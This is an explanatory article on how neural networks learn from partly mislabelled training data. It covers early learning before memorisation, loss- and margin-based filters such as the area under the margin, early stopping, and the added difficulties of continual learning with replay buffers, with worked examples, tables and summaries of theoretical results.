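# Filtering noisy labels by training dynamics: early learning, the area under the margin, and their limits in continual learning

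## What are noisy labels, training dynamics and continual learning?

Label noise is the presence of wrong labels in a training set, the examples from which a machine-learning model learns. Most research on it has been in image classification, where each example is a picture paired with the name of a class, and a neural network learns to name the class of new pictures. A photograph of a bird labelled "dog" is a mislabelled example. An example with the right label is called clean, and the noise rate is the share of examples that are mislabelled. Reported noise rates in real datasets range from 8.0% to 38.5%, according to *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Song, Kim and colleagues (2020).

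Having experts check every label in a large dataset costs too much, so researchers have looked for ways to find errors using training dynamics, the changes in a network's outputs on each example during training. Networks tend to fit clean examples before mislabelled ones, in a phase known as early learning, and a filter can use that order to guess which labels are wrong. Most such filters rely on the network training on the same data repeatedly. In continual learning, the data change over time and the network may get each example only once, so it is unclear whether the same filters would work.

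### A bird labelled "dog"

Suppose a classifier has three classes: bird, dog and cat. Given the photograph, the network produces one score per class, the logit, which can be any number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. For class k with logit z_k,

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Training then computes a loss, a number that grows as the probabilities disagree more with the assigned label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability given to the assigned class. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) gives both formulas in their general form. The table applies them to an invented set of logits.

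| Class | Logit | Probability | Loss if this is the label | Margin if this is the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 3.0 | 0.844 | 0.17 | +2.0 |
| dog | 1.0 | 0.114 | 2.17 | −2.0 |
| cat | 0.0 | 0.042 | 3.17 | −3.0 |

The margin in the last column is the logit of the assigned label minus the largest other logit. With the label "dog" it is 1.0 − 3.0 = −2.0. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (2020) notes that a negative margin means the network would have predicted some other class. The paper averages the margin over training to get the area under the margin (AUM), one of the main filters.

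The network's outputs depend on its weights, often millions of adjustable numbers. A gradient step moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, averaged over a small group of examples called a mini-batch. With cross-entropy, each example pushes the logit of its assigned class up in proportion to one minus that class's probability, and every other logit down in proportion to its own probability. The mislabelled bird pushes "dog" up by 0.886 and "bird" down by 0.844, times the step size. If a single step could shift the logits by those full amounts, the loss would fall from 2.17 to 0.90 and the margin would rise from −2.0 to −0.27. A real step acts on the weights, and its effect is usually much smaller. Ordinary training lasts for tens or hundreds of epochs, or passes through the whole training set, and the mislabelled bird pushes the logits in the same wrong direction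 in each one.

This calculation does not use the true class. A photo of a real dog taken from an odd angle could produce the same logits, and therefore the same loss and margin. Every filter based on these values can therefore confuse a hard but correctly labelled image with a mislabelled one.

### Kinds of label noise

Researchers usually describe label noise with a transition matrix, whose entry T_ij is the probability that an example of true class i is labeled j. In symmetric noise, every wrong label is equally likely. With c classes and noise rate τ, a label stays correct with probability 1 − τ and changes to each of the other classes with probability τ/(c − 1). Symmetric noise occurs mostly in experiments, where researchers randomly corrupt the labels of a clean dataset and so know exactly which ones are wrong.

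Li and Zhu (2024), in *Noisy Label Processing for Classification*, distinguish noise that draws the new label from all classes, including the true one, from noise that draws it only from the other classes. With ten classes, a nominal 50% noise rate under the first convention yields only 45% wrong labels, so comparing results across papers requires knowing which convention each one uses.

In asymmetric noise, an example's true class makes some wrong labels more likely than others. Song and colleagues give the example of a dog, which people mistake for a cat more readily than for a fish. The standard synthetic version comes from Patrini and colleagues, who used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes with 50,000 for training. They relabelled some trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes and deer as horses, and swapped some cats and dogs. The pattern of wrong labels can do more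 damage than their number. Their 14-layer network scored 87.8% on test pictures after training on the original labels and 83.7% with 20% symmetric noise. The score fell to 57.6% when 60% of the labels in five of the ten classes were wrong, an overall noise rate of about 30%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the drop is too large to put down to chance. When most birds are labelled "airplane", a network that learns the most common label for birds learns the wrong one.

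Both models give every picture of a bird the same chance of being mislabeled. In instance-dependent noise, that chance also depends on the individual picture. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, produce such noise by degrading pictures step by step and having a pool of classifiers label the results. In one example, a picture of a bird comes to resemble a frog in vegetation as visual noise increases.

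Human annotators make mistakes in much this way. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to relabel the CIFAR-10 training pictures, with three workers labeling each picture. A single worker's labels were wrong about 18% of the time. Majority voting cut the rate to 9.03%, and picking a wrong label wherever any of the three workers had given one raised it to 40.21%. Workers confused trucks and automobiles far more often than other pairs, so the errors were partly asymmetric, but statistical tests showed that they also depended on the picture. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, is valuable because it has both real human mistakes and known true labels.

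Web scraping is the other major source of noisy labels. Collectors take millions of pictures from search engines and shopping sites and use a keyword as the label. The collectors of Clothing1M, according to Li and Zhu, kept a picture if the text around it contained exactly one of 14 clothing terms. Li and Zhu put the dataset's noise rate at about 38.5%, compared with roughly 20% for WebVision, which came from Google and Flickr searches. The estimate is 8% for ANIMAL-10N, whose pictures were found by search and then labelled by 15 trained people. Scraped data can also contain pictures that belong to none of the available classes, which *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) categorizes as open-set noise.

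### Why wrong labels do harm

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that a neural network can learn labels that make no sense. Zhang and colleagues replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one and trained an Inception-type image classifier with its settings unchanged. It reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing among ten classes would give. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training, and 85.75% on the test set. On ImageNet, which has more than a million pictures and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of random labels without retuning.

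The intermediate cases matter most for label noise. Zhang and colleagues corrupted varying fractions of the labels. At every level, the network fitted the whole training set, including the wrong labels, and its test error rose steadily as the corruption increased. Corruption lengthened training by only a small factor. The usual methods for limiting overfitting did not reliably prevent it. With weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the Inception network still fitted random labels, but AlexNet did not. Song and colleagues used four common methods together and still found a large gap in test accuracy between clean and noisy training on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

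*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the result implies that architecture alone cannot explain why deep networks generalise, not that they cannot generalise. The result also matters for finding mislabelled examples. By the end of a long training run, the loss on the bird labelled "dog" is close to zero, like the loss on every other example, so whatever separates the bird from the real dogs has to come from earlier in training.

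A network memorises an example when it fits the assigned label through features peculiar to that example. *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a measure of this from the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman. The memorisation score is the probability that a network gives the assigned label after training with the example, minus the probability that it does so after training without it. If networks trained with the mislabelled bird classify it as a dog 98% of the time, and networks trained without it do so 3% of the time, its score is 0.95. A typical, correctly labelled dog would score near zero, because the other dogs in the data are enough for a network to learn to classify it.

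### Three training settings

How often the bird comes round depends on how training presents the data.

**Repeated training on fixed data** is the ordinary case. All 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures are available throughout, in shuffled order, and in 100 epochs the network trains on the bird picture 100 times. A filter therefore gets 100 readings of the picture's loss and margin over the course of training. Repetition also makes memorisation possible. Zhang and colleagues observed that their network began to fit random labels only after several passes, helped by each picture keeping the same random label in every epoch.

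**Offline continual learning** divides the data into a sequence of tasks. Experimenters commonly split an existing dataset by class, as in the Split MNIST benchmark, which turns ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. In a similar split of CIFAR-10, birds and dogs might form one task of 10,000 pictures. The network could train on those pictures for 50 epochs, then move on to ships and trucks without access to the earlier data. A filter still gets 50 readings of the bird, but they all fall within one stretch of training.

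**Online continual learning** allows only one pass through the data. In *Online Continual Learning*, a review of 81 methods, Bidaki, Mohammadkhah and colleagues (2025) list three usual conditions: data arrive in small batches, tasks do not share classes, and the model trains on each task's data for one epoch. Some studies let tasks share classes. In this setting, the model sees the bird in only one mini-batch of perhaps ten pictures.

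Online continual learning methods that see each example "once" may still train on it several times in a row. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning*, by Soutif–Cormerais, Carta and colleagues, follows a common protocol that repeats the training step on each incoming mini-batch, three times on one benchmark and nine on another. Because these repeats are consecutive, they don't give a filter the kind of record it would get over many epochs. The network also tends to learn little from one pass. In the same study, a single pass over CIFAR-100 in shuffled order, with no change of task, produced 35.3% accuracy. Patrini and colleagues reached 68.5% on the same dataset in 150 epochs, but they used a different network, so the comparison is rough. *LibContinual* (2025), however, reports strong single-pass results for networks that start from pre-trained weights, and severe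 degradation for methods that train from scratch.

### Forgetting and the replay buffer

Continual learning has its own problem, catastrophic forgetting, which occurs even with perfect labels. When a network that has learned to tell birds from dogs is then trained on ships and trucks, the gradient steps change the weights it used for the first task, and the earlier skill collapses. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, trace the discovery to McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990. A few years earlier, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had guessed that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out. The same network can learn both tasks when their examples are mixed together, so lack of capacity is not the cause.

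The most common remedy imitates that mixing with a replay buffer, a small store of past examples. At each step, the network trains on some of them alongside the new data, adding the two losses. Bidaki and colleagues found replay in 62 of their 81 methods. Since the buffer is small, a rule determines which examples it holds. Reservoir sampling gives every example in the stream so far an equal chance of being in the buffer, while a ring buffer overwrites its oldest entries.

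Neither rule depends on whether a label is right. If 40% of the stream is mislabelled, reservoir sampling will on average fill 800 of 2,000 places with mislabelled examples, and the network will then train on them repeatedly. According to *Continual Learning on Noisy Data Streams via Self-Purified Replay* (2021), such a buffer makes forgetting worse. In *Online Continual Learning on a Contaminated Data Stream with Blurry Task Boundaries*, Bang, Koh and colleagues (2022) argue that rules favouring varied examples also tend to pull in mislabelled ones, because a bird labelled as a dog differs from the other examples with that label. Selecting for low loss has the opposite problem, since the clean examples it collects are much alike.

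### How to score a filter

A label filter flags some examples as mislabelled and keeps the rest. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are mislabelled, and recall is the share of all mislabelled examples that the filter flags. Suppose 200 of 1,000 pictures are mislabelled, and a filter flags 250 pictures, 150 of them correctly. Its precision is 150/250, or 60%, and its recall is 150/200, or 75%. It also discards 100 clean pictures. Papers on selecting clean examples often define precision instead as the share of kept examples that are clean (here 700/750, or 93%), so figures are hard to interpret without knowing which convention a paper uses.

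Precision also means little without the noise rate. Flagging pictures at random would give a precision of 20% in this example and 60% in a dataset with 60% noise. Buffer purity, the share of examples in a replay buffer that are clean, also depends on the noise rate. A purity of 80% is well above what random selection would give for a stream with 40% noise, but no better than random for one with 20%. Some studies skip the cut-off and report the loss gap, the average loss of mislabelled examples minus that of clean ones. A wide gap helps, but the losses of the two groups can still overlap considerably, and a filter makes its mistakes where they do.

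## What happens, step by step, when a network trains on partly wrong labels?

In most experiments, a network first learns to classify the correctly labeled examples, then gradually fits the wrong labels. As it fits the wrong labels, it often gets worse at classifying new pictures. Researchers have measured this sequence in several ways, and the results support slightly different claims.

### Real data compared with noise

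Zhang and colleagues had shown that a network can fit random labels completely, but had not shown whether it learns real data in the same way. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues compared networks trained on real data with networks trained on two kinds of noise: real pictures with random labels, and random pixels in place of the pictures. They used CIFAR-10 and MNIST's handwritten digits.

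If a network memorised every example by brute force, no example should be easier than another. To test whether networks do this, Arpit and colleagues trained a network for one epoch 100 times, with a new random initialisation and data order each time, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. With random pixels, the examples differed no more than they would by chance. Random labels on real pictures gave somewhat more variation than chance, which suggests that the network still used some patterns the pictures shared.

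They next examined the boundaries that a network draws between classes by searching for held-out pictures whose predicted class would flip after a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice. A large share of such pictures means that the boundaries run close to many pictures, which suggests a more complicated rule. The share rose during training on all three kinds of data, and it was higher for both kinds of noise than for real data.

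In the experiments closest to ordinary label noise, Arpit and colleagues randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels. The network reached its best accuracy on held-out pictures before it reached high accuracy on the training set. Held-out accuracy then fell, while the share of pictures near a decision boundary rose sharply. Arpit and colleagues concluded that networks learn simple patterns first and memorise afterwards. But their accuracy curves average over the whole training set, so they don't directly show when the network fitted each example.

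### Following the mislabelled examples

Experimenters who corrupt labels on purpose know which examples are mislabelled and can study them separately. For the bird labelled "dog", the network can predict the true class (bird), the assigned label (dog) or some other class. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, tracked all three outcomes while training ResNet-34, a 34-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels replaced at random. Their noise formula allows a new label to match the old one, so about 36% of the labels would be wrong.

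Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled pictures. As training continued, it switched to the wrong labels and eventually memorised them. Liu and colleagues also proved that a simple linear classifier can go through the same two phases.

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, give a more detailed timetable. They trained a multilayer perceptron, a plain network with no structure specific to images, on MNIST for 200 epochs, using two hidden layers of 512 units each. They drew every wrong label uniformly from the nine incorrect digits, so the nominal noise rate equals the actual rate. The table gives averages over ten runs at each noise rate.

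| Noise rate | Mislabelled examples predicted as their true class, epoch 5 | Best test accuracy | Epoch of best accuracy | Test accuracy, epoch 200 | Epoch when 10% / 50% / 90% of wrong labels were memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 97.3% | 5.6 | 85.5% | 11.0 / 18.2 / 44.2 |
| 40% | 95.7% | 96.5% | 4.9 | 65.9% | 12.0 / 20.1 / 44.5 |
| 60% | 93.8% | 94.8% | 4.1 | 43.0% | 11.8 / 20.9 / 49.8 |
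| 80% | 82.8% | 86.3% | 3.1 | 20.0% | 10.3 / 23.2 / 71.8 |

At epoch 5, the network predicted the assigned label for at most about 3% of the mislabelled examples at any of these noise rates. With 20% noise, its predictions matched 79.0% of all training labels. Almost none of those matches came from mislabelled examples, so the network must have fitted about 98% of the clean ones by then.

The result at 80% noise is less surprising given that the correct label was still the most common one for each digit. Four labels in five were wrong, but the wrong labels were spread over nine digits. Among pictures of a 7, for instance, 20% still had the label "7", while each wrong digit accounted for only about 9%.

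Memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12 and was half complete by epochs 18 to 23. After 200 epochs, the network still had not memorised 2% to 4% of the wrong labels. For some examples, the network predicted a third digit after it stopped predicting the true one and before it settled on the assigned one. With 80% noise, it predicted a third digit for 36% of the mislabelled examples around epoch 16, but for only 3% by epoch 200.

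Baygorrea and Gomes got similar results with uniform noise on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, and with several other training settings. The results changed when the errors followed a pattern. In what they call pair-flip noise, a mislabelled digit always receives the label of the next digit, so a mislabelled 3 is labelled "4". At a 40% noise rate, the network already predicted the wrong label for 21.0% of the mislabelled examples after one epoch. Very little of that was memorisation. The network had started to learn the error as if it were a property of the class, and was predicting "4" for some 3s whatever their labels were. A network that did not distinguish mislabelled examples from correctly labelled ones would therefore have scored 19.4%.

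The study covers only one architecture and two small datasets, and all its noise is synthetic, with no instance-dependent errors. The epoch numbers in particular are not a reliable guide to other networks, because they depend on the data, the network and the size of the training steps.

### The rise and fall of test accuracy

Test pictures have correct labels, so a network gets better on them while it learns features that birds share. Learning the wrong label "dog" for one bird picture changes the same weights, which can also alter the predictions for similar birds in the test set.

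In the MNIST runs with 40% noise, test accuracy rose to 96.5% and then fell to 65.9%. With clean labels it peaked at 98.6% and ended at 98.5%, so training for a long time did almost no harm by itself. The final accuracies in the table are close to the share of clean labels, especially at high noise rates. This is roughly what would happen if the network classified each new digit by copying the label of a similar training example. Test accuracy peaked before the network had memorised even a tenth of the wrong labels.

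Larger image classifiers can show the same pattern. In *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026), an 18-layer network was trained on CIFAR-10 with symmetric label noise. Its accuracy on clean test images rose at first and then fell, while its accuracy on the assigned training labels approached 100%. Test accuracy fell more at higher noise rates.

This pattern is why people use early stopping, which means ending training, or going back to saved weights, at the epoch where the network does best on examples outside the training set. Baygorrea and Gomes found that accuracy at epoch 200 was lower than at the best epoch by 12.0 percentage points with 20% label noise, 30.8 with 40%, 52.0 with 60% and 66.3 with 80%.

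It is hard to find the right epoch to stop training without a clean test set. Training loss is a poor guide because it keeps falling while the network memorises. A rule that stopped when the loss levelled off did hardly better than not stopping at all, losing between 12.1 and 65.1 points.

Held-out examples work much better, even if their labels are as noisy as the training labels. Suppose 40% of the held-out labels are wrong, and the network's errors are spread evenly over the nine other digits. A network with a true accuracy of 96.5% would then agree with about 58% of the held-out labels, and one with 65.9% would agree with about 41%. Both scores greatly underestimate accuracy, but they rank the networks correctly. Memorising the training labels doesn't help a network match the wrong held-out labels, because it has never trained on them. With 1,000 noisy held-out examples, Baygorrea and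 Gomes came within 0.4 points of the best epoch at noise rates up to 60%, and within 2.0 points at 80%.

Label Wave, a method from 2024, needs no held-out data. It counts how many training examples change their predicted class from one epoch to the next, and stops training at the first low point in that count, before memorisation makes the count rise again. In the best setting Baygorrea and Gomes tried, it lost at most 0.2 points at noise levels up to 60% and 1.1 points at 80%.

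Early stopping also ends learning on any clean examples that the network has not yet fitted. Liu and colleagues therefore kept training but added a term to the loss that pulls each prediction towards a running average of the network's earlier predictions for that example. Because the early predictions are often right, the term counteracts the wrong labels. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, their method reached 89.2% test accuracy, against 81.9% for ordinary training, a baseline they took from earlier work.

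### When training longer does no harm

Test accuracy doesn't always peak early. In *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020), the test error of a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% random labels fell, rose and then fell again, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. In such cases, stopping early is better only if the first low point is the lower of the two. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) reports that an 18-layer network of standard width did best at the first low point with 10% noise, but at the end of training with 2.5% to 5% noise. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) trace one example of double descent to a non-standard training recipe, so the second fall may not be a general feature of learning from noisy labels.

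Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) present a stronger challenge in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs using 2,800 pictures of each from CIFAR-10, plus 1,400 pictures of automobiles randomly labeled "cat" or "dog". Late in training, small or shallow networks got worse at telling cats from dogs. Larger, deeper networks hardly got worse, and reached their best test accuracy only after they had fitted the label of every automobile.

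The automobiles are unusual noise, because a network might memorise them without disturbing what it has learned about cats and dogs. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore repeated the experiment with random labels on 1,400 other images of cats and dogs. The result was broadly the same, although some architectures showed a visible late decline. But with only two classes, about half of the random labels are correct by chance, so the real noise rate was around 10%, well below the rates at which the MNIST network lost most of its accuracy.

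It is unclear how far the result extends to ten classes and heavier noise, where *Fisher Rank Inflation* found the usual decline in a fairly deep network. Even if it holds there, the large networks memorised the random labels, so a filter would still need measurements from earlier in training.

### Three claims that are often merged

"Networks learn clean labels first" can mean that a network fits clean examples earlier, that clean examples have a lower loss at a given point in training, or that the network at first predicts the true class of mislabelled examples. Papers on label noise often move between these statements without distinguishing them. *ChronoSelect* (2025) credits Arpit and colleagues with the idea that examples with a consistently small loss are probably clean, but Arpit and colleagues' evidence was about accuracy curves and the complexity of what networks learn. *DivideMix*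 (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) goes from saying that networks learn clean examples faster to saying that these examples have a lower loss, all in one sentence.

**The network fits clean examples earlier than mislabelled ones.** In the MNIST timetable, at 20% noise, the network had fitted about 98% of the clean examples when it had memorised almost none of the wrong labels. But *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports the reverse order in modular arithmetic when each training step used the whole dataset.

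**Clean examples have lower loss at a given moment.** A loss-based filter relies on this, and whether it holds depends on when the filter measures the loss. Baygorrea and Gomes averaged each example's loss over the start of training. They then calculated how often a randomly chosen mislabelled example had a higher loss than a randomly chosen clean one, which would be 50% of the time by chance.

| Epochs averaged | 20% noise | 40% noise | 60% noise | 80% noise |
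|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 97.7% |
| First 25 | 99.9% | 99.6% | 98.0% | 84.6% |
| First 50 | 99.8% | 99.0% | 93.4% | 72.2% |

The choice of which epochs to average hardly matters at 20% noise, but at 80%, including epochs in which the network was memorising loses most of the advantage over guessing. The useful period can be even shorter when the errors are patterned. Li and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise and found that most examples had a loss close to zero after only ten epochs, which left little difference in loss for their filter to use.

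Even if a network has fit every clean example and no mislabelled ones, some clean examples can still have a higher loss than some mislabelled ones. When the network's top prediction for a mislabelled example is a class other than the assigned one, the assigned label has a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least 0.69. With ten classes, the network can classify a clean example correctly with a probability only just above one tenth, which gives a loss of almost 2.30.

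**Mislabelled examples are first predicted as their true class.** A high loss on the given label does not guarantee this. Suppose the network gives the bird labelled "dog" a probability of 0.60 for cat, 0.30 for bird and 0.10 for dog. The loss on "dog" is 2.30, so a filter would probably be right to flag the picture. But replacing the label with the network's prediction would change it to "cat", which is also wrong. A difference in loss is therefore enough for removing suspicious examples, but not for correcting their labels, which requires the network to predict the true class.

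The evidence for this claim is good when wrong labels are scattered at random. Besides the image experiments, *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes models trained on sums, some with wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. By step 4,000, the models gave the correct answer (here, 5485) for nearly all the mislabelled sums. They later memorised the wrong answers.

The claim fails when the labels no longer indicate the true class. When Baygorrea and Gomes gave every MNIST picture a wrong label, test accuracy after the first epoch was below the 10% expected from guessing, and it ended at 0.5%. The network had learned that pictures of a digit never carried that digit's label.

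## Why are correct labels usually fitted first?

Pictures of birds share features such as wings and beaks, so a network can lower its loss on all the correctly labelled ones at once by learning those features. As long as most birds have the right label, their pushes on the weights add up. A bird labelled "dog" has the same features, but its label pushes the weights the opposite way. To fit that label, the network has to rely on something that distinguishes this photograph from the other birds, perhaps an odd branch in the background, and learning that doesn't help it fit any other example.

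Researchers have proved versions of this argument under several sets of assumptions. Most of the mechanism already appears in a single gradient step of a linear classifier.

### One gradient step

Take two classes, bird and dog, and write the true class of example i as y_i = +1 or −1. The assigned label ỹ_i equals y_i for a clean example and −y_i for a mislabelled one. A share τ of the n examples, the flip rate, is mislabelled. Each input is a vector with two parts:

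x_i = y_i μ + ξ_i

The vector μ is what the members of a class have in common, and it points in opposite directions for birds and dogs. The vector ξ_i is specific to example i. We assume that these example-specific vectors all have the same squared length |ξ|² and are nearly orthogonal to μ and to one another, as random vectors in a high-dimensional space are.

Logistic regression gives each input a single score, w·x_i, which stands for the bird logit minus the dog logit. The margin of the assigned label is therefore ỹ_i w·x_i, and the loss is ln(1 + exp(−margin)). When the weights w are zero, every margin is 0 and every loss is ln 2, or about 0.693. The gradient of one example's loss is then −ỹ_i x_i/2, so a step of size η on the average loss produces the weights

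w = (η/2n) Σ_i ỹ_i x_i = (η/2n) Σ_i ỹ_i y_i μ + (η/2n) Σ_i ỹ_i ξ_i

The product ỹ_i y_i is +1 for clean examples and −1 for mislabelled ones, so the sum over μ comes to n(1 − 2τ) copies of it:

w = (η/2)(1 − 2τ) μ + (η/2n) Σ_i ỹ_i ξ_i

To get the new margin of an example, multiply these weights by its input and its assigned label. The shared part of the weights adds (η/2)(1 − 2τ)|μ|² in favour of the true class. In the private sum, only the example's own term matters, because the others are nearly orthogonal to it. That term adds η|ξ|²/(2n) in favour of the assigned label, right or wrong. The result is

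margin = ±(η/2)(1 − 2τ)|μ|² + η|ξ|²/(2n)

with a plus for clean examples and a minus for mislabelled ones. In a clean example the two terms reinforce each other, and in a mislabelled one they compete.

The table works this out for invented values: τ = 0.2, |μ|² = 1 and |ξ|² = 20.

| Number of examples | Shared term | Private term | Clean margin | Mislabelled margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3η | 0.1η | +0.4η | −0.2η |
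| 20 | 0.3η | 0.5η | +0.8η | +0.2η |

With 100 examples, the classifier shows early learning. After one step, it fits all the clean labels and predicts the true class of the mislabelled examples. With 20 examples, it memorises every wrong label in that one step, but clean examples still have larger margins than mislabelled ones. The two margins differ by 0.6η in both cases, because the difference is twice the shared term, which does not depend on n.

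This affects how a filter should separate clean examples from mislabelled ones. If η = 1, the losses are 0.51 for clean examples and 0.80 for mislabelled ones in the larger set, and 0.37 and 0.60 in the smaller. Ranking examples by loss would work in both sets, but a fixed cut-off of 0.693 would work in the larger set and flag nothing in the smaller one. The same problem could arise in a replay buffer, which is also a small set.

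Setting the mislabelled margin below zero gives the condition for early learning in this model:

n|μ|²/|ξ|² > 1/(1 − 2τ)

For the values in the table, that requires at least 34 examples. A flip rate of 0.4 would require more than 100, and at 0.5 the shared term vanishes, so no number of examples is enough.

The calculation omits some small terms that arise because random vectors are only nearly orthogonal. In 10,000 dimensions, those terms would typically shift a margin by 0.02η or 0.03η, which is too little to matter here. Real photographs don't fit the model exactly. Two birds on similar branches share some of the features that are private to each image in the model, and some birds have much less of μ than others.

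### Why memorisation follows

Running the same worked example for more steps, with n = 100 and η = 1, also produces the second phase. Each training example contributes to the weight update in proportion to 1/(1 + exp(margin)), so its contribution shrinks once the classifier has fitted its label. After one step, this factor falls from 0.50 to 0.40 for clean examples and rises to 0.55 for mislabelled ones. The table shows how much each step adds to the shared and private terms of a mislabelled example, with the private parts treated as exactly orthogonal.

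| Step | Added to shared term | Added to private term (mislabelled) | Clean margin | Mislabelled margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.211 | 0.110 | 0.69 | −0.30 |
| 3 | 0.152 | 0.115 | 0.91 | −0.34 |
| 4 | 0.113 | 0.117 | 1.08 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.103 | 1.65 | +0.01 |

The shared push weakens because the clean examples contribute less to it as they are fitted, and the mislabelled examples increasingly counteract it. Meanwhile, each mislabelled example's push along its own private direction stays almost constant. From step 4 this private push is larger than the shared one, and the margins of the mislabelled examples begin to rise. By step 10 the classifier has memorised the wrong labels.

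Liu, Razavian and colleagues proved in 2020 that a linear classifier behaves this way under conditions close to these. Their inputs come from two round clouds of points centred on +v and −v, where v has length 1 and each coordinate has random variation of size σ. Each label is replaced by a coin toss with probability Δ, so the flip rate is Δ/2. The number of examples n and the number of dimensions p both grow without limit, with p/n between 1 − Δ/2 and 1. If Δ is 0.4, there are 800 to 1,000 dimensions for every 1,000 examples. The lower limit ensures that a linear classifier can memorise the wrong labels.

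The signal also has to be strong, which means the variation σ must be below some constant that depends on Δ. The private part of an input has squared length of about σ²p, and p is slightly less than n, so the ratio n|μ|²/|ξ|² from the one-step calculation is at least about 1/σ².

Under these conditions, the direction of descent stays aligned with v (a cosine of at least 1/6) for at least on the order of 1/η steps. During those steps, the classifier's accuracy on the mislabelled examples, measured against their true labels, rises from about one half to over 99.99%. The pushes from clean examples shrink while those from mislabelled examples grow, and if training continues indefinitely, the classifier memorises every wrong label.

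Liu, Razavian and colleagues concluded that early learning is not peculiar to deep networks. However, their theorem holds only in the limit of very large n and p, and it gives no explicit value for the largest allowable σ. Their simulation used 50 points in 100 dimensions with 40% of the labels flipped. Its p/n ratio is outside the range the theorem covers, but the classifier still went through both phases.

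### Cancelling gradients in a network

In a linear classifier, similar inputs push the weights in similar directions. This has to be shown separately for a network, because an input's effect on the weights passes through the layers. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin (2023), in *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks*, showed it for two-layer networks of infinite width. At the start of training, the smaller the angle between two inputs, the smaller the angle between the weight changes that would raise the network's output for each. They measured the same pattern in networks of up to five layers with 512 units per layer.

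In a two-class problem, a wrong label reverses the direction of an example's gradient. Mislabelled birds and correctly labelled birds are the same kind of picture, so their gradients partly cancel, and the larger group sets the direction of the step. If most labels are correct, the step points the same way as it would with clean data but is shorter. The formula that Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin give for the first step implies that its length is multiplied by 1 − 2τ, the same factor as in the one-step calculation. At 40% noise (τ = 0.4), the step is one fifth as long as it would be with clean labels.

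The imbalance grows with the number of classes. An untrained network with ten classes gives each about a 10% probability. A correctly labelled image of a bird therefore pushes the "bird" logit up by 0.9, while a bird image with any other label pushes it down by 0.1. With 40% symmetric noise, the correctly labelled bird images outweigh the mislabelled ones by 13.5 to 1 on that logit, compared with 1.5 to 1 when there are two classes. This helps explain why networks can learn so much from data in which most labels are wrong.

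The calculation depends on the wrong labels being spread evenly. In patterned noise such as pair-flip, the mislabelled examples of a class all push up the same wrong logit, so the errors have a shared direction of their own, which a network can learn early.

To extend the result from the first step to a whole phase of training, Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin assume that within each class the summed gradient of the mislabelled examples stays exactly opposite in direction to that of the clean examples, and smaller. Under this assumption, they prove that the loss on clean examples falls at every step while the loss on mislabelled examples rises. For infinitely wide networks, they also prove that the advantage of the clean examples shrinks during training. In an experiment on the digits 7 and 9 with 40% noise, the summed gradient of the clean examples was about 1.5 times as large as that of the mislabelled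 examples at the start, and the two were about equal in size by the time test accuracy peaked. After that, the network began fitting the wrong labels.

Exact opposition is a strong assumption, because it ignores the private parts of the inputs. In the one-step example with 100 points, the loss on mislabelled data rises from 0.69 to 0.80, as the theorem predicts, but with 20 points it falls to 0.60. The assumption is reasonable only where the shared direction clearly dominates.

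### Clusters, and the distance the weights must travel

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, don't need that assumption, but they require the inputs to lie in K tight clusters, each containing a single class. Each class is represented by a number between −1 and 1, and any two classes are at least δ apart. At most a fraction δ/8 of the labels in each cluster can be wrong. The network has one hidden layer with a smooth activation function and is trained by gradient descent on the squared error. The hidden layer needs at least some multiple of K² to K⁴ units, depending on how the clusters are arranged, regardless of the number of examples.

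After a number of steps at most proportional to K, this network predicts the true class of every training example, including the mislabelled ones. It also correctly classifies any new input close enough to a cluster centre.

The proof allows only a small amount of noise. Two classes at −1 and 1 have δ = 2, which allows 25% wrong labels. Ten evenly spaced classes have δ = 2/9, which allows less than 3%. In experiments, networks still fit correct labels first with far more noise than this, so the low limit is probably due more to the proof, and to treating classes as points on a line, than to the networks.

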